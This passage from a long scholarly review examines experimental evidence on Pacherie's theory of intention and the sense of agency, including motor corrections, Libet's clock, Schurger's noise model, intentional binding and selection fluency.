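| The brain issues a command, but the movement does not go as predicted | Motor command alone: the person still feels fully that she moved | She may feel that she started the movement, but less in control of it |
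| An action becomes easier to select, but its effect is no more predictable | Metacognition of selection: the sense of control increases | It should not increase, unless easier selection also improves a match |
| A person is aware of a movement, its goal, her intention and her control, but not of having started it | Bermúdez: she has all she needs to judge that she is acting | Part of her sense of agency is missing |
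| A machine moves someone's arm without producing any feeling of passivity | Prinz: it feels the same as acting | She still lacks the senses of initiation and control |
| An expert becomes absorbed in a performance | Mylopoulos: authorship may fade while control stays the same | Authorship fades only if one of its components does |

Most of these tests require separate questions about starting, causing and controlling an action, because a single rating of "agency" could not distinguish the theories. The table omits cue weighting because it can fit any of the results unless the weights are fixed in advance.

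## Experiments on intending, starting and moving

Pacherie holds that M-intentions guide movements partly on their own. If so, people should sometimes correct a movement without knowing it, and occasionally even after deciding to stop. Experimenters have tested this by disturbing movements already under way. Others have studied how a P-intention starts a movement, and a few have compared intentions to act now with intentions to act later.

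### Correcting a movement without noticing

*Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects* (Fourneret and Jeannerod, 1998) describes a version of the line-drawing experiment with 13 participants. The computer turned the line 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees to one side, and participants steered their hands the other way to keep the line straight. Afterwards they greatly underestimated how far their hands had turned, and nine of them even got the side wrong. Participants did no better when they closed their eyes and drew the direction they thought they had moved.

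In Pacherie's terms, each participant had a P-intention to draw a straight line to the target, and M-intentions supplied the corrections. Participants corrected their movements accurately but reported them inaccurately, which supports a division between the two levels. Fourneret and Jeannerod drew the stronger conclusion that people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate. But the participants had just watched a straight line appear, and they may have trusted what they saw over a weaker feeling in their arms.

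Pereira, Skiba and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations*, found signs that people have more information than they report. Their 31 participants moved a cursor to a target with a joystick, and on 79 per cent of trials the computer turned the cursor's path. After each movement, participants said whether the path had been turned and rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 5. The experimenters kept the angle, which averaged about 20 degrees, small enough that participants would miss some turns. Participants detected 67 per cent of the turns. Their average confidence was 3.7 when they missed a turn and 4.6 when they correctly said there had been none. When they missed a turn, their confidence was lower the further the cursor had strayed.

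Pereira and colleagues concluded that people monitor their movements well even when they are unaware of a disturbance. However, participants were generally reluctant to report a turn, so some of those who said "no" may have faintly noticed something. "Unaware" in these experiments means only that a person did not report the disturbance.

### The angle at which people notice

Pacherie says people began to correct deliberately at 14 degrees. That figure cannot come from the 1998 experiment, where the line never turned more than 10 degrees. The likelier source is Slachevsky (2001), *Preserved adjustment but impaired awareness in a sensory-motor conflict following prefrontal lesions*, which she also cites. Slachevsky and her colleagues tested 15 patients with frontal lobe damage and 15 healthy people, gradually increasing the turn from 2 to 42 degrees. Both groups corrected equally well up to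 24 degrees. By then, 14 of the healthy participants but only three of the patients had noticed a conflict.

The angle varies widely with the task. In *Motor equivalence in motor awareness* (2026), Fasola, Betka and colleagues give a range of 6.5 to 15 degrees for earlier studies. When their own participants steered a cursor, the angle at which they were as likely to accept the path as their own as to reject it averaged 27 degrees with a joystick and 22 degrees when they leaned with the whole body. In a tracking task described in *Motor awareness and dissociable levels of action representation*, people did not distinguish a turn of 20 degrees from no turn, although they made larger errors with it. There is therefore no fixed angle at which control passes from M-intentions to P-intentions.

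Fasola and colleagues also found that people who needed a large angle to notice a turn in the hand task tended to need a large one in the body task. Since the two tasks use very different muscles, this suggests that people detect such conflicts partly at a level above the details of movement, as Pacherie proposes.

Jeannerod thinks people compare the line they see with where they feel their hand to be, whereas Pacherie thinks they compare it with the line they expected. Suppose the computer turns the line 14 degrees to the right and a participant moves her hand exactly 14 degrees to the left. The line then looks straight, as she expected. On Jeannerod's reading she could notice a conflict of 14 degrees, but on Pacherie's there is presumably nothing to notice. Pacherie's reading therefore requires the automatic corrections to fail at larger angles, so that the line visibly strays, and she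 says they do.

The joystick experiment partly supports each of them. People were more likely to report a turn when the cursor had strayed further, as Pacherie would expect. But Pereira and colleagues calculated that a person relying on the visible error alone, with the same rate of false alarms, would have detected only 42 per cent of the turns. The participants must have used other information as well. They may have felt where their hands were, as Jeannerod would say, or their motor systems may have predicted the cursor's path from the commands they sent.

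Pacherie's main evidence against Jeannerod is Marcel's vibration experiment. After their hand had gone the other way, 60 to 70 per cent of people still drew the movement they had expected to make. Pacherie points out that they could not see their arms, so they had no seen movement to compare with the one they expected. This explains why most of them noticed nothing, but not why the drawings of the other 30 to 40 per cent changed after the movement. If these people noticed a difference, they must have done so from signals in the arm or from the motor commands. Probably both visible and non-visible conflicts can alert people, and the visible kind matters more when they can see the result.

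### Corrections against instructions

People can begin to correct a movement before they know that anything has changed. Sarrazin (2016) reports that Castiello and colleagues found in 1991 that people became aware of a target's jump about 300 milliseconds after their hands had started to adjust. Pisella and colleagues (2000) then asked whether people could deliberately prevent such a correction.

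Participants pointed at a green target, which on a fifth of trials jumped to the left or right as their hand began to move. One group was told to follow the target when it jumped, and another to stop moving. The reported statistics imply only six people in each group. Participants told to stop should have halted in mid-air or, if they were too slow, touched the target's original position. However, on 9 per cent of the trials in which the target jumped, they touched its new position. They knew they had made a mistake and were frustrated.

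The unwanted corrections occurred in movements lasting roughly 200 to 300 milliseconds. In movements of up to 240 milliseconds, the two groups made corrections about equally often despite their different instructions. In movements longer than about 300 milliseconds, the participants told to stop no longer made corrections. In a second experiment, a red and a green target swapped colours, so that the green one again ended up in the other position. None of the participants told to stop made a significant number of corrections. The hand was apparently drawn by the target's movement, not by a change in which object was the correct target. A woman with damage to both posterior parietal lobes also made no unwanted corrections, which suggests that these corrections depend on a particular mechanism.

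This is stronger evidence for separate levels than the line-drawing experiment, because the levels came into conflict. The P-intention required the hand to stop, but the M-intention kept guiding it towards the target. However, the P-intention failed to control the M-intention for only about a tenth of a second, and an earlier P-intention to point had started the movement. The participants' frustration suggests that they felt a loss of control, though the experimenters did not ask them to rate it.

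### Libet's clock

*What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) describes Benjamin Libet's 1983 experiment on how a movement starts. Participants watched a dot that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the dot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity before a self-timed movement.

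When people said they had not planned ahead, the readiness potential began on average 550 milliseconds before the movement. They reported feeling the urge to move 200 milliseconds before it. Libet corrected this to 150 milliseconds because he believed people dated events about 50 milliseconds too early.

In 2021 Moritz Braun and others pooled nearly 40 experiments of this kind and found the same order of events. On average, brain activity began 479 milliseconds before the reported intention, although only six published studies had measured this interval. Across 33 studies, people placed their intention 122 milliseconds before the movement.

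In 2008 Pacherie noted that the intention whose time participants report in this task is a P-intention. She later told Derchi that it is probably "a basic form of proximal intentions", because participants already know what they will do, can prepare the movement, and only have to choose when. A P-intention normally fits a plan to a perceived scene, but this task has hardly any scene to fit it to. Participants had also agreed before the trial began to flex their wrists, so the experiment does not show when a D-intention forms or what it does.

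It is not even clear that Libet's participants were reporting the time of a P-intention. His instructions mentioned an urge, an intention and a decision. The participants usually settled on "wanting" or "urge", but people can have an urge without intending to act on it.

The order of events also can't show what caused the movement. Pacherie pointed out to Derchi that the early brain activity might cause the intention, which then causes the movement, or it might cause the intention and the movement separately. The recorded times would be the same in both cases. She thought Libet's argument had too many gaps to support a conclusion about free will.

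### How well people can date an intention

William Banks and Eve Isham tested whether people observe the moment they form an intention. Participants pressed a button that gave no sensation of a click, then heard a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds later that seemed to mark the press. The later the beep, the later they dated their intention, and they almost always dated the intention after their muscles had begun to act. In another experiment, participants saw their hand on a video delayed by 120 milliseconds, and dated their intention 44 milliseconds later on average than without the delay.

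A beep that comes after an action cannot change when the person formed the intention, so people must work out when they formed it partly from when they think they acted. The wording of the question also matters, since in the pooled experiments the interval between the reported intention and the reported movement was 28 milliseconds longer when the instructions said "urge" instead of "intention".

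Triggiani and colleagues conclude that the reported time is questionable evidence of when a conscious intention begins. This affects Pacherie's theory as well as Libet's, because on her account a P-intention exists before the person becomes aware of it, and the clock directly measures neither the intention nor the awareness.

### Selecting and starting a movement

In 1999 Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer looked for brain activity that varies with the reported time of an intention. Eight people performed Libet's task, sometimes with a fixed hand and sometimes choosing freely between hands. In both conditions they dated their intention to about 355 milliseconds before the movement. Haggard and Eimer then compared the trials with early reports to those with late ones. If the start of the readiness potential made people aware of an intention, it should have come earlier when their awareness came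 earlier, but it came later.

The lateralized readiness potential, by contrast, tended to begin earlier on trials when people dated their intention earlier. This potential is the extra activity on the side of the brain opposite the hand that is about to move, so it appears only once the brain has selected a hand. Pacherie infers that people become aware of an intention when their brain selects a particular movement, and not during more general preparation. This fits her account of initiation, in which awareness of an intention follows a check on a movement that the system has already prepared.

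Schlegel and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 and found no relation between the lateralized potential and the reported times. The original result also came from only eight people, so Pacherie's inference now has little direct support.

Haggard and Elena Magno studied awareness of starting to move. A magnetic pulse over the primary motor cortex, which sends commands towards the muscles, delayed people's movements considerably but had a much smaller effect on when they felt they had moved. A pulse over the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, delayed the movement less and the feeling more. If the feeling came only from the moving limb, anything that delayed the movement should have delayed the feeling equally. Pacherie concludes that awareness of starting arises between the preparation of a movement and the final motor command.

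Haggard and Magno measured reaction times, so their participants were responding to a signal, not choosing when to move. The results also concern only awareness that a movement has begun, which is one part of Pacherie's sense of initiation.

Pacherie also relies on reports in which people place the start of a movement before it begins. Libet's participants gave such reports, but across the 33 studies in the 2021 analysis, people placed the start 13 milliseconds after the movement began, on average. An average so close to zero removes one reason to think that the awareness of starting to move comes from motor preparation, though it doesn't rule that out.

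### Random fluctuation and the decision to move

In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the start of the readiness potential does not mark a decision. Scientists often model a decision as a process in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. Libet's participants had no evidence to go on, because their instructions were to move whenever they felt like it. On Schurger's model, their effort to comply brings activity in motor areas part of the way to the threshold, and random fluctuations do the rest. In each short interval Δ*t*, the activity *x* changes by

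Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + noise.

Here *I* is a constant push from the task, and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without noise, the activity would settle at *x* = *I*/*k*, where the push and the leak balance. This level is below the threshold, so the person would never move. Noise makes the activity fluctuate around this level and cross the threshold at unpredictable times.

The slow rise of the readiness potential then results largely from how researchers measure it. The potential is hard to see on a single trial, so they align many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. Every recording in the average ends with activity crossing the threshold, so the fluctuations just before that point tend to go upwards. Rises that lead to no movement are left out. Similarly, averaging a river's level over the days before each flood would show a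 steady rise, although rivers often rise without flooding.

To test the model, Schurger and colleagues interrupted people during Libet's task with a signal to move at once. Fast and slow responses were spread evenly over the trial, whereas people should have responded faster to later signals if activity had been building towards a planned movement throughout. The fastest responses followed a slow build-up of activity that began well before the signal, as one would expect if the activity happened to be near the threshold when the signal came.

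If the model is correct, the decision to move comes when the activity crosses the threshold, long after the readiness potential begins and perhaps at about the time people feel the urge. Schurger and colleagues took no position on whether the crossing and the conscious urge happen at the same time.

Pacherie told Derchi that she was "pretty convinced" by this account, mainly because the task is so odd. Participants have to act spontaneously on request, and she doubts that many people left alone in a room would start flexing their wrists. To comply, they have to fake spontaneity, and random brain activity gives them a way to do it. She also suggested that participants may intend to watch for urges, and that directing their attention this way may raise the activity in their motor areas. A conscious intention would then set up the conditions for the movement, and noise would determine its timing.

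Schurger's model can explain the timing of a movement in Libet's experiment, which Pacherie's 2008 account of initiation does not. She proposed that inhibition ends when the predicted outcome of a movement matches the desired one. But Libet's participants know from the beginning which movement they will make, so the match should be available throughout the trial and cannot explain why they move at one moment and not another. Random fluctuation can explain the timing. It is less relevant to the woman who gets up for water at the end of the page, because she has a reason to move then.

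### Readiness potentials and reports of intention

Readiness potentials also occur before movements that people do not report intending. In 1990 Keller and Heckhausen asked eight people to count backwards from 3521 in threes, and watched for stray movements of their wrists and fingers. Movements that the participants were unaware of followed a readiness potential, though it was smaller on average than the one before conscious movements.

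Derchi described to Pacherie an experiment by the philosopher Adina Roskies and her group, in which people acted on a suggestion given under hypnosis. They chose when to make each movement but had no conscious feeling of having intended it, and the readiness potential still occurred. The activity behind it is therefore not enough to produce an experience of willing. The result does not show whether these people had a P-intention they were unaware of or moved without one.

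The hypnosis result may not apply to everyone, because people who respond strongly to hypnosis may also experience intentions in an unusual way. Triggiani and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Lush and others in which highly hypnotisable people dated their intentions to about 20 milliseconds after the movement, while the least hypnotisable dated theirs to about 100 milliseconds before it.

Pacherie replied to Derchi that the readiness potential begins about two seconds before a planned action and is shorter when an outside signal triggers the action. She thought this could mean that conscious will affects the brain's preparation. But planned and triggered actions differ in other ways, including the time available to prepare, and the hypnotised participants showed the potential without any feeling of will.

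*Tuning into the brain* (2025) reanalyses five of its research team's earlier experiments and offers another explanation for the link between the readiness potential and intention. It proposes that the brain activity behind the potential helps produce people's reports of intending and, in some experiments, prompts them. This activity is among the last stages of processing before a movement, so it is useful to someone trying to tell whether she is about to move. The proposal fits Pacherie's suggestion that Libet's participants watch for urges, since they may be noticing a rise in motor activity.

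If so, the potential should come before the report, and the delay between them does not show that the intention came too late to matter. Banks and Isham's results indicate that people also use information from after the movement. But the 2025 analysis is about reports, and a person may have an intention before anything prompts her to report it.

### Intending to act now or later

In a 2014 experiment that Triggiani and colleagues describe, Mikkel Vinding and colleagues adapted Libet's task to compare immediate intentions with delayed ones. The 22 participants formed an intention to press a key and either acted at once or waited for the dot to go round the clock once. They dated the immediate intentions to 58 milliseconds before the press and the delayed ones to 2,558 milliseconds before it. The researchers found what they called an "intention potential", which began about 380 milliseconds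 before the reported time of the delayed intentions. It was further forward on the head than the readiness potential, and it was absent when people simply waited after an outside cue.

This suggests that forming an intention for later involves brain activity distinct from the final preparation of the movement, as Pacherie's division between D-intentions and P-intentions would lead us to expect. The reported time of the delayed intention is less informative than it looks. The dot took about 2,550 milliseconds to go round, so it was back in the same place when participants pressed the key, and they could have given the "right" answer by reporting its position at the press.

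The delay lasted about two and a half seconds on every trial, so the difference might have come from waiting rather than from the kind of intention. Vinding, Jensen and Overgaard (2015) therefore varied the delay in *The time between intention and action affects the experience of action*. Fifteen people watched a clock with a changing letter at its centre. In one condition, they pressed a key as soon as they intended to. In the other, they noted the letter shown when they formed the intention and pressed when it reappeared one, three or five seconds later. In some blocks, a tone followed the press. The effect should have grown with the length of the wait if delay alone mattered, but should have been similar for all the delays if there are two kinds of intention.

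The table shows when people placed the press, in milliseconds after it actually occurred. Negative numbers mean that they placed it too early.

| Delay | Press alone | Press followed by a tone | Shift towards the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 | 58.5 | 23.0 |
| 1 second | 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 seconds | −6.8 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| 5 seconds | −9.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 |

In both conditions, people judged the press to be earlier after any delay than after no delay, and these judgments did not differ significantly between the three delays. Vinding and colleagues took this as evidence for two kinds of intention. The temporal binding of the press to the tone, in the last column, fits neither prediction. It was weakest after one second, and about as strong after five seconds as with no delay.

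A timing fault spoiled the data on when people heard the tone, so the researchers ran a second experiment. In it, the perceived time of the tone shifted further towards the press for delayed intentions than for immediate ones, by a similar amount at every delay. Delayed intentions therefore seem to change the experience of acting, though they do not strengthen every measure of binding.

The letters may account for part of the difference. A participant with a delayed intention waited for a particular letter and pressed soon after it appeared. If she confused the time of the press with the time of the letter, she would place the press too early by about the same amount after every delay. A participant with an immediate intention had no letter to wait for. To rule this out, experimenters would need a condition in which people press in response to a letter without forming an intention earlier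 in the trial.

Even without this problem, delay would be an imperfect test of Pacherie's distinction, because the distinction is not only about timing. D-intentions usually leave details open, but the delayed intentions in these experiments specified a key, a hand and a cue. They resemble Gollwitzer's if-then plans more than they resemble an intention to get some water later. A better test would keep the delay constant and vary how much of the action people still had to decide.

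## Experiments on causing, controlling and choosing

Pacherie connects the feeling that one's movement caused an effect with temporal binding, the shortening of the perceived interval between an action and its effect. If the two occur together, researchers can study this part of the sense of agency without asking people to report it, and many have tried to do so since 2002. Researchers have paid less attention to what makes people feel in control before an effect occurs, and to choice, which Pacherie's scheme does not include.

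### Measuring binding with a clock

In *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) used an adapted version of Libet's clock to study when people think their actions and the effects of those actions occur. In some blocks of trials, nine people pressed a key whenever they liked and judged when they had pressed it. In others, they only heard a tone and judged when it occurred. In the crucial blocks, the key press caused a tone 250 milliseconds later, and participants judged the time of either the press or the tone.

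The experimenters also replaced the press with a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex, which made the finger twitch. As a further control, they gave a pulse elsewhere on the head, which made a click but moved nothing. The table shows how many milliseconds late people placed each event. A negative number means they placed it too early.

| First event | First event alone | First event, with tone following | Tone, after first event | Change in interval |
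|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary press | 6 | 21 | −31 | 61 shorter |
| Twitch | 83 | 56 | 46 | 58 longer |
| Click | 32 | 25 | 7 | 1 shorter |

People judged a tone on its own to be 15 milliseconds late and a press on its own to be 6 milliseconds late. With these errors, a press and a tone 250 milliseconds apart should have seemed 250 + 15 − 6 = 259 milliseconds apart. When the press caused the tone, people judged the tone to be 31 milliseconds early and the press 21 milliseconds late, so the perceived interval was 250 − 31 − 21 = 198 milliseconds. Binding therefore shortened the perceived interval by 61 milliseconds, and three-quarters of this came from the shift in the perceived time of the tone.

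After a twitch, the perceived interval grew instead. Haggard and colleagues speculated that the brain separates events that the person's own agency cannot have linked, but they acknowledged that the surprise of the twitch might be responsible. The size of this effect depends heavily on the baseline, because people judged a twitch on its own to happen 83 milliseconds late. The interval after a twitch is 119 milliseconds longer than the one after a press when the baselines are taken into account, and 42 milliseconds longer when the two intervals are compared directly.

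In a second experiment, twelve other people pressed a key and judged when they heard a tone that followed 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds later. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the tone's perceived time shifted towards the press by 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds for the three delays in turn. When the delays were mixed, it shifted by only 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay and not at all at the longer ones. Binding was strongest when the tone came soon and at a predictable time.

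### Prediction and inference

The brain could produce binding by predicting the tone while preparing the press, or by inferring afterwards that the press caused the tone. Pacherie's account of intentional causation includes both prediction and inference. Her main evidence for prediction is Haggard and Clark's finding that a magnetic pulse disrupts binding if it moves the finger of someone about to press a key.

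Moore and Obhi (2012), in *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency*, also take this result to support prediction. But the pulses came at random, so participants could not tell when their finger would move, and later researchers found that such unpredictability may itself reduce binding.

Engbert and Wohlschläger tested prediction without interrupting anyone, by varying how often a key press produced a tone. People judged that they had pressed the key later, nearer to the tone, when the tone followed 80 per cent of presses than when it followed 20 per cent. This shift occurred even on trials without a tone, so expecting the tone was enough to cause it. The shift did not occur when a device moved the finger.

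In *Awareness of action* (2008), James Moore and Haggard separated the two sources within one experiment. A press produced a tone on 75 per cent of trials in one condition and on 50 per cent in the other. On trials without a tone, the perceived time of the press shifted further in the 75 per cent condition, which only a stronger prediction could explain. In the 50 per cent condition, participants could not predict the tone better than chance, yet the perceived time of the press shifted further on trials with a tone than on trials without one. The tone must have changed when people thought they had pressed, even though they heard it after pressing.

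These results fit Pacherie's account, in which feedback matters more when predictions are unreliable. But the prediction may be simpler than a forward model of the action. Moore and Obhi describe a further analysis in which trials without a tone showed binding only if the previous trial had included one. Participants may just have expected the last event to repeat.

*Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* (2012) rejects motor prediction altogether as the source of binding. The disagreement may be partly verbal, since a person can predict that something will happen without predicting what it will be. Moore and Haggard varied whether a tone would come, whereas the 2012 paper concerns predicting which event an action will produce. An account of intentional causation may need only the prediction that something will happen. The sense of control needs more, since even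 Pacherie's novice tennis player knows that her stroke will send the ball somewhere.

### Wegner's experiments on false authorship

Daniel Wegner tried to show that inference alone could produce a feeling of having willed something. In his best-known experiment, published with Thalia Wheatley in 1999, a participant and the experimenters' accomplice rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse. Together they moved a pointer around a picture of many small objects, stopping every so often. After each stop, the participant rated how much she had intended to stop there.

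The participant also heard words through headphones. On some trials, a word named an object, such as a swan, and the accomplice secretly forced the pointer to stop on it. As Wegner's theory predicts, participants rated these stops as more intended when they heard the word a few seconds before the stop than when they heard it half a minute before or just after.

In a later experiment, participants watched themselves in a mirror while another person behind them extended both arms forward, where the participants' arms would normally be. Participants who heard the instructions for each gesture in advance reported more control over the arms than those who did not.

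Wegner's pointer experiment shows less than he claimed. Participants had their fingers on a moving board and had agreed to make regular stops, so they were partly responsible for what the pointer did and had little evidence about who had stopped it. They could reasonably use their recent thoughts as a clue. Moreover, the rating concerned intention, so someone who had just thought of a swan might say that she had meant to stop there without having felt her own hand stop the board.

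A woman who reaches for a glass has much better evidence, because her own motor system has prepared the reach. Moore, Wegner and Haggard tested in 2009 whether this evidence makes a difference. Participants heard a high or low tone, pressed a key or had their finger moved for them, and then heard another high or low tone. They judged the interval between the movement and the second tone to be shorter when the tones matched, but the match had much less effect when they had moved voluntarily. Moore and Obhi conclude that inference matters most when the motor predictions that normally dominate are missing.

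Wegner had therefore found a real influence on judgments of authorship, but in conditions that made it unusually strong. The 2009 result also fits Pacherie's view that a matching thought can contribute to the sense of agency without being its main source. This argument holds only if binding measures something about agency.

### What does binding measure?

Many researchers now doubt that it does. As Pacherie noted, people show binding even when they only watch someone else act. In 2015 Marc Buehner repeated the 2002 experiment but had a machine press the key instead of making the finger twitch with a magnetic pulse. Binding was weaker than for voluntary presses but still occurred. He and Gruffydd Humphreys had also found that an intentional action produced no binding if it did not cause the later event. Their results suggest that people bind causes to effects, whether or not the cause is their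 own action.

NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post about a study led by Keisuke Suzuki and Warrick Roseboom, calls this causal binding. If the brain infers that two sensations have a common cause, it perceives them as closer together in space and time. An intention would then matter only as one sign among others that two events belong together.

To test this, Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*. Participants pressed a virtual button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw the button go down by itself, then estimated the delay before a tone. Their estimates were equally short when they pressed the button and when they watched the hand press it, and longer when the button moved by itself. But they reported more agency when they pressed the button themselves, so the difference in their feeling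 of agency did not affect binding.

Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, suspected that a known bias had hidden a real effect. People who judge a mixture of long and short intervals tend to pull their estimates towards the average. Wiesing and Zimmermann therefore repeated the experiment with 26 people, this time presenting each interval length in its own block. The average estimates were 271 milliseconds for participants' own presses, 308 for the button that moved by itself and 335 for the virtual hand.

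This seems to strongly support the role of intention. But when they mixed the intervals again, as Suzuki had, they still found more binding for participants' own presses, so the bias does not explain why the two teams disagree. A direct replication of the original experiment also failed to reproduce its results. Neither theory explains why the interval seemed longest after the virtual hand. Causal binding should have made it seem shorter than after a button that moved by itself, and intentional binding gives no reason to expect a difference.

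In *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2023) made the first of two events about equally predictable in every condition by removing a cross from the screen to signal it. Then the participant pressed a key, the experimenter pushed the participant's finger down on the key, or a tone played. A final tone followed, and participants estimated the interval between the two events. The 43 people in this experiment judged the interval to be no shorter after their own press than after the experimenter's push, but shorter in both cases than between two tones. A second experiment, which replaced the final tone with a visual event, gave the same pattern.

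Kong and colleagues concluded that binding comes from predicting events and combining sensations, including the feeling of the finger moving. Their comparison is fairer than most earlier ones, but the participant felt the experimenter push on purpose, and people show binding for other people's actions too. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and they added participants after the first 24 showed no difference, though they used statistics that allow this.

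Results from other laboratories also conflict. In *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* (2024), binding clearly distinguished voluntary presses from movements produced by an electrical current in the muscles. In one experiment in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), people either moved their hand to switch on a virtual light or had it moved for them. At delays of 400 and 600 milliseconds, the perceived interval shrank more when somebody else moved the hand. The paper concludes that the participants had no implicit sense of agency, but this assumes that binding measures agency, which the result gives some reason to doubt.

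Another test is whether people with more binding also report more agency. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* (2024) found no correlation among about 80 people, with or without depression. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the questionnaire measured people's sense of agency in general, and someone who feels powerless in life could still feel that pressing a key made a tone.

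Reviewers have become more cautious about the link between binding and the sense of agency. In 2012 Moore and Obhi called it compelling, though not yet fully understood. A 2019 review by Tanaka and others found that the size of the binding effect depends heavily on the comparison condition. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* (2024) summarises research that attributes binding to causation rather than intention, with predictability and attention as possible contributors. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* (2025) still describes the link between binding and agency as debated. Kong (2026) notes in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* that measures of binding and direct reports of agency often do not correlate.

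Binding is therefore not a reliable measure of the sense of agency as a whole. Pacherie can accept this more easily than most, since she used binding to explain only the sense of intentional causation. But if a button that moves by itself can also produce binding, as the critics suggest, the mechanism she describes may explain how people perceive causes in general. She would then need something else to explain why pressing a switch feels like *making* the light come on and not just like seeing one event lead to another.

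### Feeling in control before the outcome

In the experiments with hidden arrows, people felt more control over the colours that followed matching arrows. This suggests that the sense of control has another source, the ease of selecting an action, which psychologists call selection fluency. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014), in *From action intentions to action effects*, argue that comparator accounts cannot easily explain the result, because predicted and actual effects can be compared only after the effect occurs. Selection fluency is available before the person moves.

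Brain scans and magnetic stimulation support the claim about timing. When the hidden arrow conflicted with the response, activity increased in the angular gyrus, a region of the parietal lobe, and people reported less control when this activity was greater. A magnetic pulse that disrupted the left angular gyrus while people were selecting their response removed the effect of the hidden arrows on felt control, but a pulse just after the colour appeared did not. The pulse did not change how quickly people responded, so it apparently disturbed the monitoring of the selection rather than the selection itself.

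These experiments show that a source of the feeling of control comes before the outcome. They do not show that people feel in control at that point, because participants gave their ratings after seeing the colours. They also do not rule out Mylopoulos and Shepherd's suggestion that the hidden arrow acts as a prediction of the movement. A comparison between that prediction and the selected response would happen at about the same time.

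The ratings could also reflect a judgment rather than a feeling. Stenner, Bauer and colleagues (2014) provide some evidence against this in *Subliminal action priming modulates the perceived intensity of sensory action consequences*. They found that when hidden cues made an action easier to select, its effect also seemed less intense, as self-produced sensations usually do. Participants who merely inferred control from how easy it was to respond would have had no reason to perceive the effect as fainter.

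Sidarus and others also made the outcome less certain. Each key usually produced its own set of colours, but on a third of trials it produced the other key's colours. The researchers expected ease of selection to matter less when the colour was unexpected, because the colour would already have shown that something had gone wrong. Instead, felt control fell significantly only when a conflicting arrow was followed by an unexpected colour.

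Pacherie says that the feeling of being in control is a weighted result of several comparisons. If the weights were fixed and the brain added the results, a conflicting arrow would lower the rating by the same amount whatever colour followed. The finding counts against that version of her account. Chambon and colleagues suggest that people assume they are in control until they have enough evidence against it. This would also help explain why people feel positively in control when a comparator detects no error, because the feeling would be the starting point and errors would only take it away.

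The extra sense of control in these experiments is an illusion, since an easy choice gave participants no more influence over the colours. But in ordinary life, people who find it easy to choose an action often know what they are doing. Chambon and colleagues propose that people learn to treat ease as a sign of control, but are unsure when people rely on it. An expert tennis player might do so because she has learned where her backhands go, or a beginner might because she has nothing better. If Pacherie is right that her novice feels little control over a lucky shot, the novice presumably found the stroke hard to select, or the ease of selecting it did not make up for her poor prediction.

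### Choosing an outcome and making the movement

In most of these experiments, people who move voluntarily also have some choice about what to do or when. *Choosing, Doing, and Controlling* (2017) separates choice from movement. Participants received painful heat or a mild electrical sensation on the skin, at a higher or lower level. In some conditions they chose the level, and in others they followed an instruction. Separately, they either made the movement that produced the sensation or had their hand moved for them. A participant could therefore choose the stronger heat without making the movement that turned it on.

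Choosing the outcome and making the movement each strengthened binding independently. Free choice also made intense sensations seem weaker, but only when participants had made the movement themselves. If binding has little to do with agency, the first result shows less about agency than it seems to. The second result does not depend on binding, but people may also find pain easier to bear when they have chosen it.

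Pacherie's scheme can account for the contribution of movement, which belongs with initiation and control, but it has more difficulty with choice. A participant who follows an instruction also intends to bring about the stronger heat, and can predict it as well as one who chose freely. Their P-intentions may be identical. They differ in how they came to have the intention, which none of Pacherie's five components represents.

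Several other studies have found that people estimate shorter intervals after free choices than after instructed ones. Kong cites evidence that coercion can also reduce binding, even though people carry out the movement normally. But free choices also involve more options than instructed ones, may demand more attention, and leave the person more responsible for the result. Any of these differences could affect a judgment of time.

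In *The role of intentionality, predictability and their interactions on the markers*, Pech, Berry and Cleeremans varied predictability independently of choice. On each trial, participants saw nine words in a grid. They picked one freely, pressed the key for a word that the computer had marked, or watched the computer pick one. A tone and a picture followed. Depending on the condition, the picture matched the selected word always, a third of the time, or a ninth of the time.

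The researchers report that people's own ratings of agency depended on what they chose, while binding depended on what they could predict. Pacherie's approach should lead researchers to look for this sort of separation, which would explain why the two measures so often disagree. However, the ratings may have favoured choice because one of the statements was "I felt control over the selection". Someone who had followed an instruction could truthfully disagree with this even if acting had felt the same to her. The researchers also lost the binding data from the first 15 of their 51 participants because of a recording fault.

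Even in these experiments, most people who chose also moved. Kong argues that researchers should study "Decision-level Agency", the experience of making and committing oneself to a decision, whether or not any movement follows. She argues this partly because generative AI can influence people while they are still deciding what to do. Her proposal would extend the research to mental action, which Pacherie set aside in 2008.

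### Deliberation and the feeling of willing

Pacherie has since studied decisions experimentally with Guillaume Pech, Emilie Caspar, Axel Cleeremans and Uri Maoz. They asked whether an action feels more willed when the person has a reason for it, and whether it feels even more willed after the person has thought harder. A grant for research on the neurophilosophy of free will funded the study, though it measures what its title calls volition.

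Pech, Caspar and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition*, recruited 50 people to play a game collecting virtual paint. On each trial, participants saw two packages and chose one by squeezing a grip in their left or right hand. Each package contained a balloon, which added paint to one bucket, and a token, which added paint to another. A full bucket could earn points, which the experimenters later converted into money.

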